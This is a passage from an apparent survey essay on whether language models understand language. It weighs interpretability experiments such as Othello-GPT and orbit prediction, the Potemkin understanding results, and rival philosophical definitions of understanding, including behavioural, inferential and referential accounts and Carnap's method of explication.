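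The Anthropic researchers also reported that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these two models are now old. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from 2026, warns that as models grow, their abilities may further outpace researchers' understanding of how they work. The tracing experiments show that some models work in intermediate steps, but not how much of a current model's behaviour is produced this way.

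### Sums without a general method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how several language models do simple arithmetic. They found that the models relied mostly on a small share of their neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Each neuron raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern, and together they usually raised the correct answer's probability the most. The researchers found neither a table of stored answers nor anything like the method children learn at school.

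One neuron might favour answers between 90 and 99, another answers ending in 5, and a third odd numbers. Together they favour 95, although none of them computes the sum. The version of Claude that added 36 and 59 did something similar, so the finding was not limited to the models in the original experiment.

This result is good evidence that a model can give correct answers without using one general procedure. It supports the Statistical Hypothesis less clearly. "The answer is between 90 and 99" is a fact about a number, and a neuron that responds to the size of a number isn't just responding to which tokens occur together. People also combine rough estimates with checks on the last digit. The result is stronger evidence against the view that a model grasps the principle of addition than against the view that some of its states represent numbers.

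These models are from 2025 or earlier and produced their answers directly. A current model can write out intermediate steps or run a program, as GPT-6 Astra could when it solved the physics problems described earlier. Its correct answers might then depend on a general procedure, even if its network still adds by combining such patterns.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler accurately described the planets' paths as ellipses without knowing what force caused them. Newton's law of gravity later explained why the planets move that way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits acquires Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their next positions very accurately, even in systems it had not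 seen.

They then gave the network a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet. A network that already used Newton's law should need few examples to do this well, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb that did not carry over to a new task.

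Their general test, called an inductive bias probe, gives a network many small tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the true state of the world. For a board game, they assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and look at how it labels the rest. If D is the set of examples, the network's tendency to respect the state is

P(same label for x and x′, after training on D | x and x′ lead to the same position),

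averaged over many choices of D. Its tendency to distinguish states is 1 minus the same probability for pairs that lead to different positions. A network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

On Othello, the networks tended to give the same label to different positions if the same moves were legal in both. They had apparently organised games around what they needed to predict rather than around the board itself. This doesn't contradict the earlier intervention results, because a network can use the board to find the legal moves and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns something new.

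*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to how the researchers set up the training. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Since gravity depends on distance, a network that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to find the law.

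Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how much of the past it could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

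The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given only the most recent positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it does better by computing the acceleration. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve without computing the acceleration.

The first experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without grasping the underlying law. The second shows that a transformer need not fail in this way. Neither result fits the Statistical Hypothesis well, because an ellipse is a real feature of the orbit, not an artifact of how the orbit is represented in the data. The experiments also don't show how well current language models understand physics, because these networks were trained only on positions, whereas language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks.

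### Correct definitions and failed applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the sceptic about words. It tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but when completing a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

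The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but they often failed to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. Their average error score on this task was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means guessing. They also made many mistakes when writing their own examples or editing existing ones.

The Statistical Hypothesis predicts this pattern because definitions appear in many texts in similar words, so a model can reproduce one without being able to apply it. A teacher can test students by asking them to define a rhyme scheme because a person who can define one can normally recognise it. If a model can often define concepts that it can't recognise in examples, its correct definitions are much weaker evidence of understanding than a person's.

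A defender of the Semantic Hypothesis can reply that the models did much better than guessing, so they had some ability to apply the concepts. Rhyme is also a poor test for a system that receives words as tokens, not sounds. More importantly, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their error rates can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. The gap between defining and applying concepts is still worth testing in newer models, because a high score on definitions alone would not reveal it.

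### From game boards to ordinary words

Othello-GPT refutes one general argument for the Statistical Hypothesis. Titus thinks it is most straightforward to assume that a model trained to predict text tracks facts about word placement. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict tokens, yet the board position explains its predictions better than any known pattern in the order of moves. A network can therefore meet something like the Functioning Criterion for a small world even if its training never rewards it for representing that world.

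It is less clear that the network's states are about an Othello board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as a test case for what it means to understand a system. Its account needs "bridge principles" to compare the network with the game, including a convention, supplied by people, that assigns each token to a square. Suppose someone built a panel of 64 lamps that switched between off, red and green according to the same rules. The network's states would match the lamps as well as they match the discs, and nothing in its training would favour interpreting them as discs rather than lamps.

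The experiment therefore provides more evidence about inferential semantics than about referential semantics. The network has learned how moves are related, including which ones a given sequence allows or rules out. To say that its token for C5 refers to a square on a real board, we would need a further reason, such as the history of its training data or a link to people who play the game.

Karel's instructions raise a similar problem. The meaning of "turn right" in that language is exactly what it does to the robot on the grid, and the text includes the grids. A network that worked out every step would have nothing left to learn about the instruction. No such rule gives the whole meaning of "promise" or "grief", and even the English word "move" has several senses, since people can move house, move a chess piece or be moved by a film.

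Ordinary text also leaves most of the world unstated. A record of an Othello game determines the position completely, while a story about a family may never mention the colour of their house, and its characters may lie. A network trained on such text can gain less from tracking every detail of the situation, and can more often do well enough with typical associations. The networks trained on human Othello games suggest how relying on associations could go wrong, since they did well in familiar positions and failed in unusual ones.

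Simple stories are closer to ordinary language than games or programs are. In a 2021 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, researchers gave two language models further training on short texts about changing situations, then looked for those situations in the models' activations. They found evidence that the models encoded the situations at least weakly. To learn whether such a model uses what it encodes, researchers could change the encoded location of an object, such as the chocolate in the story of Maxi, and check whether everything the model writes afterwards fits the new location.

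## Weaker definitions of understanding and which systems meet them

Whether Othello-GPT or a chat model understands anything depends partly on what counts as understanding. Titus requires that the contents of a system's states explain how it works. Other writers require less, or something different, and by their definitions language models already qualify or could. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that researchers who use words like "understanding" in different senses risk talking past one another.

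Six cases help compare the definitions: a thermostat, the WordNet database, Block's conversation machine with its giant table of stored replies, Othello-GPT, a current chat model and a four-year-old child. WordNet groups English words that share a meaning, such as "car" and "automobile", and links the groups by relations such as "is a kind of", but it does nothing until somebody searches it.

### Good answers

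Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by how well a system answers questions. Nobody simply understands, they point out. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore represent a subject as a large set of questions, each with a probability of coming up, and give every possible answer a score S between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A system understands the subject if

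average S ≥ PG, and P(S = 0) ≤ RID,

where PG is a pass mark, such as 0.7, and RID is a very low limit on ridiculous answers. "I don't know" can earn a high score if experts can't answer the question either, but not if the question is 1 + 1.

The limit on RID depends on how many questions the system should be able to answer without saying anything ridiculous. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ must be at least 0.95, so RID can be no higher than about one in 2,000.

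They look only at answers because they follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our whole conception of a thing lies in its practical effects. They think that if everything a system does fits the claim that it understands, we should accept the claim, and that we would learn nothing more by looking inside the system. They consider rival requirements, such as having a world model, too vague to settle an argument.

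In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models passed on very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but failed on larger ones. GPT-6 Astra has since solved 49 of 50 physics problems, which supports the condition on average score but not the one on ridiculous answers. If those problems were a random sample of a subject, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's formula would put the model's true average at 0.89 or higher, with 95% confidence, well above the pass mark. But 50 questions are too few to show that ridiculous answers are rare. Even if the one wrong answer was not ridiculous, the true rate r could be as high as the solution of (1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which is 5.8%. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, the model would have to answer about 6,000 questions without a ridiculous reply.

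A system can shorten the test by explaining its answers. If it states the exact procedure it used, such as a program, the examiners can give it credit for every other question the procedure covers. This works only if the system used that procedure and would use it again. Evidence about the system's internal workings would help establish both, although Leyton-Brown and Shoham exclude such evidence from the definition.

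Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition requires much of what a teacher looks for in a pupil, including range, reliability and the ability to admit ignorance, but it doesn't restrict how the answers are produced. They acknowledge that it leaves out understanding that people and animals show without answering questions, as when a dog obeys a command or someone comforts a grieving friend.

### Useful attributions

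When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume they want to catch the bus, and we can predict that they will wave to the driver without knowing anything about their nerves or muscles. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) apply it to understanding, which they regard as something we attribute to others because doing so is useful. In their view, whether to attribute understanding to a language model depends on how much this helps us, not on whether the model really has the relevant mental states.

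Van Dijk and colleagues argue for this with Searle's Chinese Room. If a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the person following the rulebook, nobody outside would notice any difference. We can't observe other people's mental states either, so they conclude that anyone who denies a machine "real" understanding is making a claim about something nobody can observe. The argument is less convincing for language models than for the room, because researchers can measure and change a network's activations. Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to such research, but they see it as a different level of explanation.

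Attributing mental states to a system helps in some cases but not others. Engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics than with guesses about what the rover wants, but someone using a chat model may get better results by supposing that it has confused two things or expects a certain kind of input. Scientists may have reasons to avoid such talk even when it helps users, because they also want theories that are simple, cover many cases and fit what is known about the brain.

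This approach keeps the everyday purpose of talking about understanding, which is to predict what others will do and cooperate with them. It drops the assumption that the question of whether a system understands has one correct answer regardless of our aims. A user might find it useful to say that a model understands her, while an engineer repairing the model might not, and neither would be mistaken.

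### Relations between words

Someone who knows that buying a car means buying a vehicle grasps inferential semantics. Picking out the car in a street requires referential semantics, which relates expressions to things in the world. A common moderate view is that language models have only the inferential part.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a large share of meaning comes from how concepts relate to each other, a view based on conceptual role theory. We understand "justice" although there is no object to point to, and "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, we would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and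 attach to a letter to have it delivered. Because the concept of a stamp is related to the concept of payment, people knew at once when credit cards appeared that they could buy stamps with them.

For Piantadosi and Hill, a model that correctly connects stamps with letters, payment and delivery has part of the meaning of "stamp". They think text can teach these connections because human concepts shaped the text, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity causes them. They don't claim that models have all of human meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role and accept that Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. But they compare the octopus to people before chemistry, for whom "water" had meaning even though they didn't know it was H₂O.

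According to Søgaard, a model has inferential semantics if and only if it has learned a world model, by which he means something we can draw as a network of linked concepts. The network must cover a good share of everyday concepts, and some of its links must match relations that people recognise, such as "is a kind of" or distance in time. He sets no exact threshold for coverage, but compares a network with too few concepts to a list of two translated words, which nobody would call an English–German dictionary.

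This definition still requires a system to draw consequences from what someone says and to explain one word using others, but not to connect words with things. A system could therefore meet it and still be unable to find a coconut on a beach.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reject the distinction Søgaard (2022) draws between inferential and referential semantics. They argue that inferential semantics in people depends on reference, because the relations between words result from using words to talk about reality. They call a machine's supposed inferential semantics "just syntax", meaning patterns in how symbols are arranged. They grant that a model can encode which words are synonyms or which name family members, but they think these patterns have meaning only for a human reader. They accuse Søgaard of changing the definition to get the answer he wants, like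 someone who defines flying as moving in the air and then jumps up and down to prove he can fly.

They also mention theorem provers, programs that work out which formulas follow from others, and observe that nobody thinks these programs understand the formulas. This is a good objection to the view that drawing valid inferences is enough for understanding. Søgaard can reply that a theorem prover covers too few everyday concepts. But a theorem prover loaded with all of WordNet's links would have both the coverage and the inferences, and he would have little reason to deny that it understands.

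Their argument about people is weaker, because even if we acquire the relations between words by talking about the world, a system might acquire them in another way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* also questions whether any machine processes only syntax. To follow a rule about a symbol, a machine must at least identify the symbol and its position, which the paper calls "minimal semantic contents". That is a very weak sense of meaning, because a vending machine that identifies coins would seem to have it too.

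### Matching other representations

Søgaard goes further than Piantadosi and Hill and argues that language models also have a kind of reference. He says we have no direct access to things in the world, only to representations of them, such as what we see. He therefore distinguishes strong reference, a relation to the things themselves, from weak reference, a relation to some representation of them. A model has weak reference if its world model is rich enough to be matched to such a representation, and if the match helps explain why the model succeeds at its task and isn't accidental.

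Two representations can be matched without any labels by comparing the distances within each. Suppose that in a language model the distance between "dog" and "wolf" is 1, between "dog" and "car" 4, and between "wolf" and "car" 4.5. A separate model, trained only on pictures, represents three kinds of object, A, B and C. The distance from A to C is 2, from A to B 8, and from B to C 9. Each of these is twice the corresponding distance in the language model if A is the dog, B the car and C the wolf, and no other pairing fits.

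Real representations match much less neatly, but researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without translated examples. They have also matched language models to image models with very little help, and found similarities between language models and both factual databases and brain recordings. Søgaard argues that the bilingual dictionaries would have been impossible if models had learned only syntax and inferential semantics.

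The dictionaries do not quite show this. Matching English to French connects one set of texts to another, and speakers of both languages might relate their words in similar ways because they lead similar lives. The match with images is better evidence, since pictures are not language. Another objection, raised by the mathematician Max Newman in 1928, is that similarity of structure is too easy to find, because we can always choose relations that make two sets of things match. Søgaard replies that in a language model the measure of distance is fixed in advance and that the relations must be ones people recognise.

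Weak reference requires words to correspond systematically to kinds of things, but it doesn't require contact with particular things. If "dog" were exactly as far from every other word as "wolf" is, we could not tell from the distances which was which. The same problem arises for two people called Anna who lead nearly identical lives. Søgaard accepts that structure works better for some words than for others. He thinks it suits colour words, whereas names get their reference from the people who use them.

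### Who accepts which part of meaning

Søgaard's survey of 2025 sorts the dispute into five standard positions and adds a sixth, his own:

| Position | Relations between words | Reference through a matching world model | Reference through chains of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No semantics | No | No | No |
| Word relations only | Yes | No | No |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chains of speakers | Yes | No | Yes |
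| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only after training on conversation |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He lists Searle, Bender and Koller, Landgrebe and Smith, and Titus as denying that language models have any semantics, and Piantadosi and Hill as accepting only relations between words. He defended matching structure in his earlier papers.

People can refer to things they have never encountered, such as enriched uranium, because the words reached them through a chain of speakers. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that language models may inherit reference in the same way, from the people who wrote their training text. Baggio and Murphy reply to this argument in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Søgaard reports their objection that models work with tokens, which often have no history of use, as one of several. For example,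 nobody has used "appiness", a fragment of "unhappiness", to refer to anything.

Søgaard thinks such chains are too easy to join. They would give reference even to a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. He also rejects the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose a model already converses so well that training it on conversation changes none of its parameters. The model and the resulting chatbot would be identical, but on this view only the chatbot would understand, and the same would hold for every copy of each. He attributes this view to Coelho Mollo and Millière, among others, though it fits them only loosely, because they think text prediction alone can sometimes be enough.

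He claims that sceptics who deny that language models have any semantics largely agree with moderates who accept that models capture relations between words. Whether a model's grasp of synonyms counts as syntax or as inferential semantics depends on how we define syntax. He therefore charitably interprets Titus and others as holding the moderate view.

His dispute with Landgrebe and Smith seems partly verbal. Both sides accept that models encode synonyms, and they disagree about whether to call this semantics. But Landgrebe and Smith also hold that only people can draw inferences, and that disagreement is not about wording. The disagreement with Titus is not merely verbal either. She can accept that a model carries information about which words imply which others, while denying that these relations explain how it works. Experiments that change a network's activations could show that she is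 wrong.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, which they trace to Wittgenstein among others, that understanding something means seeing connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to both pictures of the bridge and text about it. On this account, each feature is a direction in the model's activations.

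State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. When the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, a later part of the network can add the direction for San Francisco, which amounts to recalling where the bridge is. Training fixes these connections, but a model can also track a situation that changes as the text goes on, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a dynamic form of state-of-the-world understanding.

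Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. A model has it when a compact mechanism produces the right answer for a whole class of cases, as in the network that learned to add numbers on a loop. Many language models also contain a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared once, it predicts "Jordan" after the next "Michael". This mechanism works for any name, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

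The three levels keep the ordinary idea that understanding comes in degrees and lets us deal with new cases. They don't require consciousness, or that what someone understands normally guides what they say. A model may contain a good mechanism that doesn't determine its output. In research on syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe, mechanisms that responded to content outweighed one that correctly tracked logical form. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its conclusion was that some apples are institutions.

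### The definitions applied to six systems

The writers themselves give only some of these verdicts, and the rest follow from applying their definitions:

| | Good answers | Useful attribution | Word relations | Weak reference | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Hardly ever | No | No | None |
| WordNet | Only about words, with a search program | No | It is a world model but did not learn one | It may match, but makes no use of the match | None |
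| Giant lookup table | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Othello-GPT | Yes, for legal moves | Sometimes | No, too narrow | No, too narrow | Concepts and facts |
| Current chat model | High marks, but the limit on ridiculous answers is a harder test | Yes, in everyday use | Yes | Probably | Concepts, facts and some principles |
| Four-year-old | Good marks on simple subjects, but too many ridiculous answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three, judging by behaviour |

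WordNet does better than Othello-GPT on word relations because of how Søgaard defines a world model. He writes that a database such as WordNet can be one, since it covers many everyday concepts and labels its links clearly. His definition doesn't require the network of concepts to do anything. His test for inferential semantics, however, requires a system to have learned a world model. People built WordNet by hand, so it can be a world model without passing the test. Piantadosi and Hill would have another reason to exclude it, because they look for internal states that affect one another, and WordNet's entries are static.

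Othello-GPT fails this requirement because it covers only a board game, although researchers, including Søgaard, have discussed it as a leading example of a network with a world model. A thermostat also fails because it responds only to temperature. Søgaard says in lecture slides that a similar device, the centrifugal governor, which regulates engine speed, may have a model but does not have a world model.

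The lookup table meets both definitions that consider only behaviour. Leyton-Brown and Shoham even accept looking up an answer in a precise table as a proper explanation of it. People talking to the machine would also find it useful to treat it as understanding them, since none of them could search the table by hand. The table fails the other definitions because its entries are not connected to one another.

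If understanding a subject only requires giving good answers about it, Othello-GPT meets the definition when the subject is legal moves in random games. Its top prediction is illegal much less often than once in 2,000 moves. The version trained on human games makes far more illegal moves and does not meet the definition.

Unlike the lookup table, the four-year-old fails the requirement for good answers. A child who says "goed" instead of "went" is applying a general rule that she cannot have copied from adults, which suggests principled understanding. But few four-year-olds could answer 2,000 questions, even about their own toys, with only one ridiculous reply. Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer this limit only as an example and agree that people can understand a subject despite an occasional lapse. A looser limit would let the child pass, but would also make it easier for a chat model to pass.

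## What is lost when the definition is weakened

If we loosen a definition until a chat model meets it, we may learn more about the definition than about the model. Titus raises this objection to the loosest definition in the dispute, under which a system understands words if it is sensitive to statistics about where they occur. She agrees that language models have this sensitivity, but argues that anyone who calls it understanding must also revise what we believe about people.

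### Word patterns as meaning

The definition rests on a strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, according to which a word's pattern of use in a language is its meaning and not just a clue to it, so a record of the pattern would also be a record of the meaning. Titus considers this highly contentious because it leaves out the relation between words and the world. A representation plausibly has to stand in some relation to dogs to mean *dog*, and a record of word positions doesn't guarantee that. Supporters sometimes cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, who connected meaning with use. Titus replies that by "use" he meant the many social activities in which people speak, which is far more than the placement of words in text.

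She takes a milder version more seriously. It holds that meaning depends partly on word statistics, and that this is enough for a model of those statistics to represent meaning too.

In reply, Titus returns to Linda, the outspoken philosophy graduate. Bhatia found that word vectors reproduce people's apparent mistake about Linda, and he thought this agreed with an earlier theory by Shafir and colleagues. On that theory, readers judge how typical each answer would be of a person who fits the description. Titus objects that this judgement is about people, whereas the vectors only record how words go together. A reader who makes the judgement attributes a property to Linda, and so needs some grasp of what would make someone a feminist or a bank teller. Similarly, a person has to recognise tables and chairs to notice that they tend to stand together, but a program can detect that "table" and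 "chair" occur together in text by recognising just the two words.

Her argument from this contrast has five steps:

1. Suppose that sensitivity to word statistics is all that understanding takes.
2. People seem to have something more, which is sensitivity to the things their words refer to.
3. If the supposition is correct, only word statistics drive people's behaviour in the relevant cases, and the further sensitivity is an illusion.
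4. The supposition therefore leads to an error theory of human understanding, a view on which our ordinary claims about it are systematically false.
5. We should avoid such a theory if we can, so we should reject the supposition.

She adds that the definition defeats its own purpose, because people wanted to know whether machines can interact meaningfully with their surroundings, as people and many animals do. If people turn out not to do this either, machines may meet the standard, but their defenders have made "a much less interesting and exciting claim". She notes that most defenders say models have the understanding we normally attribute to people, and don't present themselves as lowering the standard.

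### Whether the error theory follows

The third step doesn't follow if the supposition is only about what is enough for understanding. Owning a bicycle is enough to count as owning a vehicle, but that doesn't mean people with cars own only bicycles. Similarly, tracking word patterns might be enough for a machine to understand, while people both track word patterns and recognise dogs.

The definition leads to an error theory only if we add the claim that word statistics alone produce people's behaviour. Bhatia comes close to this claim when he suggests that vectors might underlie human judgements like the one about Linda. Even then, the error would be limited to judgements of this kind. The participants only read about Linda and did not have to identify her in person, so they could have answered by word association and still been able to recognise a bank teller behind a counter.

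Someone might instead hold that tracking word patterns is the whole of understanding. People would still be able to recognise dogs, but this ability would no longer count towards understanding the word "dog". That is hard to accept, because a person who knew that "dog" goes with "leash" and "bark", but couldn't tell a dog from a goat, would understand the word as well as anyone.

Titus's argument is therefore strong against people who equate understanding with tracking word patterns, but it doesn't refute those who consider such tracking one of several kinds of understanding.

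### Several kinds of understanding

Biologists already use some concepts this way. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives the example of vision. Light makes the light-detecting cells in vertebrate eyes more negatively charged, while many of those in insects and molluscs respond in the opposite way. A biologist can study vertebrate vision, for which the first mechanism is essential, or animal vision, which includes both. Saying that a fly sees does not imply that human vision is any less capable.

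Mitchell and Krakauer suggest something similar for understanding. In their account, people typically understand things through compact models of causes, which they can build from little data. Large AI systems exploit correlations on a scale no person could, and this might count as a new form of understanding. They mention DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They expect systems of this kind to do best on problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited but the causal mechanisms are strong.

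This weaker claim is informative because it could be false. It may already be wrong about the limits of what models can do. The physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved drew on a large literature, but they also required it to work out how known equations change in a new case. A claim about kinds of understanding is useful when researchers can test its predictions this way. Saying only that models have "their own kind" of understanding, without specifying what that kind enables or rules out, explains nothing.

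### What the weaker claim can cost

If the definition is weak enough, it becomes trivial to say that language models understand. Sceptics already accept that the models track which words occur together, so calling this "understanding" adds no new fact. Shevlin considers the same worry about belief. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and has beliefs about how to do so. If that were enough for belief, the category might be too broad to be informative about people or language models. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are only about chess, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost every subject people put into words and can combine them to reach new conclusions. This reply avoids triviality by adding requirements, which strengthens the definition again.

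Another cost is that people may establish a conclusion in the weak sense and then use it in the strong one. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that researchers gave standard tests names like "general language understanding" and "reading comprehension", as if a high score required humanlike understanding. The test on which BERT came close to human level, until researchers removed cues such as the word "not", was called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. The name invites this reasoning:

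1. A system comprehends arguments if it scores about as well as people on the task.
2. BERT scores about as well as people on the task.
3. So BERT comprehends arguments.
4. Anyone who comprehends arguments can still follow them when no single word gives the answer away.
5. So BERT can still follow arguments when no single word gives the answer away.

The first three steps are fine as long as "comprehends" means only what the first step says. The fourth is true of comprehension in the ordinary sense, but nothing in the first step supports it. The conclusion was false, since BERT's performance fell to chance. If we replace "comprehends arguments" with "scores well on the task" throughout, it becomes obvious that the fourth step needs its own evidence.

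Titus worries most that weakening the definition may lead people to trust or humanise systems that don't deserve it. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. In another study, roughly two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a chance above zero of having conscious experiences, though an answer of 1% would count. Shevlin also links relationships with chatbots to cases of psychosis, suicide and attempted murder, in which the user's belief that the chatbot had a mind often made things worse.

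Philosophers' definitions probably cause very little of this. The survey's organisers attributed people's beliefs mainly to chatbots' behaviour, such as gradually changing their tone or asking unprompted questions, and Shevlin stresses that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human. A weak definition can still make these impressions seem justified. A company could advertise a companion app that "understands you" and defend the slogan with the app's test scores, although a lonely customer would take the slogan to mean much more.

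### Carnap's conditions for a better concept

A definition can depart from ordinary usage without being wrong. Scientists often deliberately replace vague concepts, a method the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. In a passage quoted by De Benedetto (2023), Carnap describes it as turning an inexact, prescientific concept into a new exact one. He adds that we should first make the old concept as clear as we can with informal explanations and examples.

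The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, lists his four conditions for replacing an old concept with a new one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve the uses that matter. It should be more exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating laws or connecting with established theories. It should also be simple, but simplicity only decides between candidates that meet the other conditions equally well.

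Similarity leaves room for large changes. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped doing so because another classification served their research better. Nor does a vague concept have only one correct replacement. Carnap's own work on confirmation shows why it can help to have two. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean either

P(H | E) > t, for some high threshold t, or P(H | E) > P(H).

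Evidence can "confirm" a hypothesis in two senses. In the first, it leaves the hypothesis likely to be true. In the second, it only makes the hypothesis more likely than before. If a test result raises the probability of a rare illness from 1% to 20%, it confirms the illness in the second sense but not in the first. Philosophers who mixed the two senses could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Exact definitions prevented this, and they could also prevent people from mixing two senses of "understanding".

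We can apply the four conditions to Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, on which a system understands a subject if its answers score well on average and are almost never ridiculous. The definition is simple and far more exact than the ordinary concept. Once examiners have chosen the questions, the pass mark and the limit on ridiculous answers, and experts have scored each answer, the examiners only have to count.

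The weaker definition does less well on similarity to the ordinary concept of understanding. By this definition, Block's giant lookup table understands, and a four-year-old who says too many silly things does not. On Carnap's view, these departures from ordinary usage might be acceptable if the definition were fruitful enough. Classifying whales as mammals rather than fish was also a departure, but it lets biologists infer that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. A lookup table and a physicist who both pass the examination may have little else in common. From their scores we can predict how they will answer more questions of the same kind, but not how either would handle a different kind.

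The weakened definition works well as a replacement for "can reliably answer questions about this subject", which may be all a hospital choosing software needs, but not for "understands" in a theory of how minds and machines work. Brun (2016) draws a related distinction, reserving "explication" for changes to concepts that serve theory and excluding those that add exactness for purely practical reasons.

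The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that when we replace a concept, we only "change the subject" and leave the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing of value is lost when exact concepts replace vague ones. This answer has some force against the question of whether a model "really" understands, if nobody can say what "really" adds. It is weaker against Titus, who asks the fairly clear question of whether a model's states track things or only the words for them. That question remains open however we define "understanding".

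### Undemanding attributions

Some weaker definitions lose less than they seem to. Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models where these states can be defined in undemanding terms, but urge caution about consciousness. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, on which believing that it is raining means having an internal state with that content and the right causal role. For example, the state might combine with a desire to stay dry and lead someone to take an umbrella. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, so they call the simpler state "F-belief".

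If F-belief is defined by a list of conditions, the claim that a model meeting those conditions has F-beliefs can be criticised as trivial. Proponents of F-belief reply that the list isn't arbitrary, because the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state that people have in a richer form. They offer this as a working hypothesis, which would gain support if F-beliefs explained behaviour in people and machines alike.

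F-belief is less demanding than consciousness, but it still requires a state with content that causes behaviour the way a belief does. This is close to what the Functioning Criterion requires. Titus could accept the definition and still deny that language models have such states. Her complaint about weakened definitions applies to those that replace content with word statistics, which F-belief doesn't do.

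Grzankowski and colleagues also turn the demand for an error theory against the sceptics. Because many people naturally attribute beliefs to chatbots, they think a theory that rejects these attributions should explain why so many people are wrong or give other good reasons for rejecting them. They accept that science can correct everyday categories, as when biologists concluded that kelp is not a plant. Titus can partly explain the mistake, because people also credited Eliza with understanding. But few people today would say that Eliza understands, while many experts still say that language models do, so Titus needs a fuller explanation of why the experts are wrong.

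Shevlin asks which mental concepts depend on how a system works inside, and calls these concepts "deep". Mental imagery is an example. People with aphantasia report little or no imagery, yet many can work out how an object would look if it were rotated, a task that other people solve by picturing it. We say that they solve the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery. Belief and desire are "shallow" by comparison, because we usually attribute them from stable patterns of behaviour.

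Titus's argument requires understanding to be at least somewhat deep, and everyday usage supports her. If a pupil gives correct answers and we then find out that he memorised them, we conclude that he didn't understand the subject, although his answers haven't changed. But we also expect him to fail on new questions. It is less clear what we would say about a pupil who used a strange method that never failed.

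Whether someone believes something may not always have a yes-or-no answer. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone in their family, but they don't seem to adjust their beliefs about the rest of the world to fit. Some philosophers place such delusions between belief and imagination. Shevlin proposes describing beliefs along several dimensions, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much emotion they carry. A similar profile for understanding could record that a model draws consequences well but has no contact with the things it writes about. A user would learn more from that profile than from being told only that the model understands.

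### Standards that rise or shift

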